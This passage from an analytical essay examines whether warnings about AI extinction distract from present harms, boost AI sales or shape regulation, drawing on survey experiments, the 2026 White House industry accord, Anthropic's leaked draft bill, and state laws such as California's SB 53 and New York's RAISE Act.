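| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. If they also distracted people from immediate harms, the figures for those harms should be negative, but only one is. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed significance after correction (adjusted p = 0.051). In Study 3, the difference was small and positive. The p-value for Study 3 implies that its result is compatible with a fall of at most about 0.2 points, so any distraction effect of this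 kind is probably slight.

In every group of Study 3, participants rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones. They also thought the immediate harms were more likely, but judged the two about equal in impact. Hoes concluded in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussing long-term risks does "not automatically" take attention away from present problems.

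Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who writes AI Snake Oil, admitted in response to the paper that he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He had changed his mind more than a year before the paper appeared.

Because the control group read nothing, the experiments cannot fully separate the effect of reading about extinction from the effect of reading about AI at all. Five headlines are also very little exposure compared with years of news coverage. The main limitation is that Hoes and Gilardi measured the concern of ordinary people, whereas Gebru and her co-authors were largely worried about regulators. Legislatures have a fixed number of hearings and foundations a fixed budget, so they may have to trade one subject for another even if their voters and donors do not. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* treats the experiments as evidence against distraction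 in individuals, but leaves open the questions of funding, expertise and institutional agendas. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examined the institutional version in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Most of them are academic philosophers, though Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. They found that critics had mostly made the argument in interviews and opinion pieces, so they wrote it out formally. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

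- hype and investment increase;
- technology executives dominate public debate on AI policy while arguing for self-regulation;
- AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
- political leaders concentrate their bills on future AI.

The second premise is that risk talk with these effects distracts from the harms AI causes today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it is real, whether risk talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

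They accept that investment rose but see no evidence that risk talk caused the rise. They also accept that executives are prominent in policy debates, but point out that tobacco and energy executives were prominent too, and usually played risks down. On this view, AI executives get their power from their money and position, and would have it without any talk of extinction.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that companies steer discussion towards the future. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, its chief executive called the results unacceptable and took the feature offline. The same year, whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from alerting regulators to safety risks. A company that wanted the public to be afraid would have little reason to do that. On politicians, Swoboda and colleagues cite American measures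 on deepfakes, fraud and bias that followed the rise of extinction talk.

They also reject the second premise as stated, because attention is not always zero-sum. But they grant that some trade-offs exist. For example, someone worried about present harms might spend money on removing bias from training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider useless.

Swoboda and colleagues argue more convincingly about causation than about how companies talk. Google's apology for a faulty product shows how it handled an embarrassment, but is little evidence of which risks its executives prefer to discuss. The 2024 examples are also dated. Bengio writes that when he briefed the UN Security Council in autumn 2026, Altman and Amodei gave speeches "very similar" to his. And when Swoboda and colleagues say there is no evidence for an effect, they mean that nobody has demonstrated one, which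 doesn't prove that there is none.

Their list of people who have made the distraction argument includes Gebru and Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs. Clegg said that current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. A technology company can gain by calling talk of extinction a distraction, just as another might gain from such talk, so being useful to a company doesn't make an argument wrong.

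### Which warnings move people

Extinction could crowd out other subjects only if people found it compelling. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that most Americans did not. The researchers surveyed 1,063 people in October 2025 about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Fifteen times, each person saw four messages and picked the most and the least compelling. This method forces people to choose, whereas a rating scale lets them call everything important.

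Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, where it came fourth of six.

Trippenbach and colleagues work for advocacy and communications organisations and want the public to press for rules that reduce catastrophic risk. They recommend talking about jobs and children because they think this will create demand for regulation in general. This is nearly the reverse of the critics' accusation, since people worried about extinction are proposing to draw attention to nearer harms. Critics might still object to using job losses to recruit support for another cause.

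The survey measured which messages people found compelling, but did not record whether anyone then signed a petition. It also predates Coxon's resignation. Public attention to AI risk surged after the resignation, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter. A dramatic resignation may be more effective than a slogan.

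### Whether warnings bring in money

No study has isolated the effect of extinction warnings on sales or investment. A good test would be to show the warnings to a randomly chosen half of a group of buyers or investors and compare how much each half then spends.

Hoes and Gilardi come closest to testing Serazio's argument that danger makes AI look powerful, and that looking powerful makes it seem worth buying. Their headlines about existential risk raised AI's perceived capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, which supports the first step. The second step remains untested. Someone can think AI more capable of ending civilisation without thinking it more useful at work, and may well decide not to use it there. Study 2 also asked about the "perceived power of AI", which is closer to what Serazio means, but the article reports no result for that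 question.

High valuations cannot show that warnings about AI attract investment. According to figures that Swoboda and colleagues cite, funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, and the pause letter and the extinction statement followed within months, so investors could have been responding to the product, the warnings or both. Swoboda and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money and the resulting speed of development caused the alarm. Better models would also increase both revenue and fear, even if neither affected the other. A useful study would compare companies with similar products whose executives talk about the danger differently, as Clegg did at Meta and Amodei does at Anthropic.

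Executives do say that a reputation for safety helps them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because it was known for some responsible practice. He encourages them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. "Sometimes there is also a similar dynamic for customers, or for media," he adds. But the advantage he describes comes from a company's conduct, and he does not say that warnings of catastrophe attract anyone.

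### What caution costs

Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he gave the example of the first Claude model, which the company held back for roughly six months because it was unsure the model was safe. Such losses are relevant to the charge that safety talk is marketing, because companies expect advertising to earn back what it costs.

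The latest example came on 30 November 2026, when Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining Anthropic's next model, the longest and most expensive stage of building it. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, in a passage reposted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

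Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that wants much slower development, estimated a far smaller effect. Eli Lifland (2026) wrote in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues while the training run waits. He thought their model somewhat underestimated the effect. He considered Amodei's promise to wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model for AI research more significant. He estimated that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up as AI took over more of the work.

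Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things. A company that releases its model six weeks late may lose customers to a rival even if the delay barely changes when dangerous capabilities arrive in the world. So the estimate shows that the delay adds little safety, but it doesn't show that the delay cost Anthropic nothing. A cynic could still answer that Anthropic gained more from the goodwill its announcement earned than it lost from the delay, and no public data settle the question.

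The clearest commercial losses were involuntary. In summer 2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with US export controls, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, after officials found that it had similar capabilities. In both cases, a belief that AI was dangerous kept products from paying customers, which counts against the idea that alarm always helps the industry. However, the officials were judging particular models, not reacting to talk of extinction, and the restrictions may have made the models sound more impressive.

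People inside the companies do not expect caution to be rewarded. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in July, staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a petition acknowledging that no laboratory could realistically slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Benton likewise says that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety. This fits one version of the critics' charge quite well. If talking about danger is easy and acting on it is hard, a company under pressure will talk more than it acts, which is what Bengio accuses the chief executives of doing.

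## Does safety talk deflect regulation or produce it?

Laws are the usual remedy when companies talk about danger more than they act on it, but Gebru charged on Democracy Now! that the talk protects companies from new rules and from liability under old ones. On 29 September 2026, the heads of the largest American AI companies signed a set of voluntary safety standards at the White House. Gebru called the signing a performance in an interview with the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻, *专访｜“随机鹦鹉”论文作者、谷歌前AI伦理负责人格布鲁* (2026). She argued that when executives say their models are frighteningly powerful, officials take this to mean that a rival must not get such models first and that regulation must not slow the companies down.

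The computer scientist Talia Ringer had made a related argument the day before the signing. Ringer (2026) wrote in *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations* that companies can "launder responsibility to the tools they build" if people believe that AI tools might destroy humanity "of their own volition".

### Three claims about capture

Critics use "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the industry they should restrain, for outcomes that call for different evidence.

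Some say that alarm about AI helps the industry avoid binding rules altogether. Higdon (2026) argues in *AI Techno-Utopianism and Doomsday Threats Distract From Big Tech's Current Harms* that companies use fantasies of technological dominance to distract from weak finances and demands for regulation. A binding law passed because of the alarm would count against this claim.

Others expect safety talk to produce rules, but weak ones that the companies write themselves. In *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (2026), the antitrust writer Matt Stoller says that executives "engineered a slow-motion panic" and that the greater danger is letting them decide how the public governs them. The passage of a law does not refute this view, since the law could be weak. Testing it requires comparing what companies ask for with the stronger proposals under consideration at the time.

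A company may also want strict rules if they hurt its rivals more. A small developer, for example, may not be able to afford the auditors and lawyers needed to comply. In that case, the company's support for a tough law isn't a sign of good faith, and who has to comply matters more than how strict the law is.

All three claims can be true of different rules at different times, but a rule that doesn't exist cannot burden competitors. A critic who switches to another claim whenever the evidence contradicts the current one makes the charge untestable.

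### What the companies signed at the White House

The accord, titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", runs to two pages, one of them signatures. Donald Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the text. Each company promises four layers of control:

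- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep the models from hacking into systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

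The companies also agreed to meet regularly to write safety standards, and the text says that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

Nobody can enforce the accord's commitments. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called it "morally binding", praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" and said about ten people would watch over the enterprise. They add that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society told them that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm.

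This outcome is close to what Gebru describes, since executives issued warnings for weeks and then promised to regulate themselves. It is harder to show that the warnings caused the weakness. On the day of the signing, Trump also said that he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology, because the United States was leading. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

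An earlier episode supports the same conclusion. *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that in May Trump postponed signing an order on AI oversight because he feared it would weaken America's technological edge. The draft invited companies to give the government 90 days to test new models before release, and the order he signed in June cut this to 30 days. Testing was voluntary in both versions. The Washington Times (2026) reported that others attributed opposition to the order to Musk, Zuckerberg and the former White House adviser David Sacks, and that OpenAI had reportedly supported it. The industry's reported worries were about product timelines and sharing models with allied countries, not extinction.

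An administration with these views would probably not have asked Congress for a strict law if the companies had kept quiet. The warnings may have produced a weak promise where there would otherwise have been none. The watchdog group Public Citizen accused the industry of warning about cyberattacks after blocking regulation, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* (2026). This charge of hypocrisy fits the order of events better than the charge that the warnings themselves blocked regulation.

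Gebru's claim about liability is also too broad. The accord gives no company immunity, and a voluntary statement cannot repeal a statute. It might slightly increase companies' legal exposure, because the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as deception, as it has done with privacy policies. In California, a 2025 law, AB 316, rules out the excuse that worries Gebru and Ringer. It bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Gebru's claim is more plausible as a prediction about enforcement, since officials who trust companies to police themselves are less likely to take them to court.

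### Anthropic's draft bill

The best evidence for the weak-rules claim is a confidential bill that Anthropic, the company with the strongest reputation for caution, had been showing to members of Congress. Politico published it on 16 October 2026. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment. AI companies could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The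 bill would also override some state laws.

Politico noted that the thresholds resemble those in California's SB 53. The California law uses them to define the dangers that a company must plan for and disclose, while Anthropic's draft would let the government step in only when a danger meets the thresholds and is imminent.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compared Anthropic's draft with a stronger proposal already before Congress, the FRONTIER Act of Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. He found Anthropic's version much weaker and thought it arguably made a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it already was. He concluded that business interests had won. Anthropic had a recent commercial reason to want a high bar for stopping a model, since US export controls had taken two of its models off the market for several weeks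 that summer. This evidence is circumstantial, but a claim about motive needs evidence of this kind.

A spokesperson for Anthropic replied that the draft contained "sensible policies" from a framework the company had promoted openly since June. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, added that congressional offices had asked what the framework would look like as a bill. He said the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted, partly because the company's newer ideas about slowing development were not ready for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this reply and rejects it. He accepts that nobody circulates an ideal bill, but argues that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what is in it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports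 that Anthropic conceded its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

Most of the people who attacked the draft bill were safety advocates. Hashim and Mowshowitz both take catastrophic risk seriously, as does Alex Bores, another critic Hashim cites, who sponsored New York's AI safety law. They objected because the bill would do too little about that risk. If talk of catastrophe simply served the companies, we would not expect the people who believe it most to have forced Anthropic to retreat.

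### The laws that fear of catastrophe produced

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by Senator Scott Wiener, was the first serious American attempt to write this fear into law. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety protocols, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued over mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million.

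OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. Anthropic asked for amendments, got several of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported it. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had signed the extinction statement the year before, while Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, dismissed such fears. All three companies lobbied against the bill, so executives' statements about extinction did not reliably indicate what their companies wanted from legislators. OpenAI's opposition supports the charge of hypocrisy, but it undermines the idea that alarm about AI protected companies from regulation, because that alarm had helped to create the bill.

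Newsom's reasons for the veto were also awkward for the critics, because he stopped a binding law with an argument similar to one made by AI ethics scholars. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, regardless of whether they were making critical decisions or working in high-risk settings. AI ethics scholars also want regulators to look at how people use AI today.

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto, following a report from experts he had convened. The law took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If an incident puts someone's life in imminent danger, developers must report it within 24 hours. They may not punish whistleblowers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed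 the bill. Meta lobbied against it, and OpenAI urged Newsom to treat companies that had made similar federal or European commitments as already compliant.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). The legislature had passed a much harsher bill, with first fines of up to $10 million and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated weaker terms before signing it in December 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result. But a political fund financed by Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz made Bores its first target when he ran for Congress.

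Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026 and in force from the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

These laws refute the claim that safety talk leaves the industry without binding rules, but they better fit the claim that it leaves the industry with weak ones. SB 53 left out SB 1047's shutdown requirement, compulsory audits and liability for catastrophic damage, and New York dropped its ban on dangerous releases. Public concern about catastrophe gave legislators a reason to act, and lobbying then limited what they could pass.

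The state laws show little sign of burdening smaller rivals, since their heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, the same companies that supposedly wanted the rules. Federal policy gives this version of the charge more support. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others in August to discuss regulating frontier models. It kept the resulting rulebook private, and this secrecy annoyed smaller laboratories. Smaller companies can hardly prepare for these rules, because only their larger competitors have seen them.

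### The accord and SB 53 on Wagner's test

In 2018, Wagner proposed six criteria for telling serious commitments from empty ones. By these criteria, a promise and a statute about the same dangers can differ greatly.

| Wagner's criterion | White House accord | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Early, regular participation by outsiders | No. The companies meet one another, and the text names no other participants. | Partly. The state consults outsiders when it reviews the law's definitions, but companies need not consult anyone. |
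| Independent external oversight | Partly. Each company has an outside auditor. Nothing on who chooses or pays the auditor. | Yes. A state office receives incident reports and the attorney general can sue, though no audit is compulsory. |
| Transparent decisions, with reasons | No. Nothing on publishing audits or decisions. | Mostly. Companies publish their frameworks and justify major changes, but may redact trade secrets. |
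| Stable, justified standards | No. The text lists some dangers and leaves the standards to later meetings. | Partly. The statute defines catastrophic risk, but each company sets its own thresholds. |
| No substitution for fundamental rights | No. Nothing on rights. | Yes, narrowly. The law leaves other legal rights intact and adds protection for whistleblowers. |
| Clear relation to existing law | No. The text mentions possible future laws, and nothing on conflicts with present ones. | Yes. The duties add to those in other laws and give way to federal law. |

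The accord comes closest to meeting Wagner's criteria on oversight, because Wagner asks for independence but does not insist that the overseer's work be public. But Gebru told 澎湃新闻 that evaluators may share funders, beliefs and friends with the companies they assess. Her example was METR, the evaluation group that Joe Benton joined after leaving Anthropic. She said its backers include Jaan Tallinn, who led an early investment round in Anthropic. Her doubt applies more strongly to evaluators the companies pay directly, which Anthropic's draft would allow.

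A company can comply with SB 53 by publishing a modest framework and keeping to it, because the state does not decide how safe a model must be. Wagner's criteria don't capture this weakness. They also concern procedure, so laws about bias and bioweapons would score the same if they had the same procedures. A good score therefore shouldn't reassure critics who think SB 53 covers the wrong harms.

### What the laws leave out

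SB 53 counts harm as catastrophic only if a single incident crosses the 50-person or $1 billion threshold. A wrongful arrest, a biased hiring system or an underpaid data worker cannot reach that threshold. People injured by a model cannot sue under the law, because only the attorney general can enforce it. Gebru's list of neglected problems includes the water and energy that data centres use, the unlicensed use of writers' and artists' work, and chatbots that are addictive or dangerous for children. The technology journalist Paris Marx also wants regulation to deal with such harms first (Goodman 2026, *Regulation Should Target AI’s Current Harms, Not Superintelligence Possibilities*).

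The gap is real, but SB 53 does not appear to have kept California from legislating on these subjects. Two weeks after signing it, Newsom signed AB 316, which bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, and SB 243, which regulates companion chatbots and lets injured users sue the companies that run them. This is limited evidence from one state, but it shows that legislators can deal with both kinds of harm in a single session.

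The European Union looks like a better case for the critics, because its rules on catastrophic risk are in force while its rules on harms such as biased hiring software have been postponed. The AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which address large-scale "systemic" risks, have applied since August 2025. Its duties for high-risk systems cover hiring, credit, education and policing, where AI ethics researchers have documented much of the harm. Those duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

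However, the reasons for the delay had little to do with superintelligence or extinction. The European Commission said that the technical standards that companies needed to comply were not ready, and that it wanted to reduce the burden on business. Dozens of European companies had asked for a pause in 2025, arguing that the rules threatened Europe's competitiveness. The same amendment banned apps that make fake nude images of real people, a harm that already has many victims. That ban took effect on 2 December 2026.
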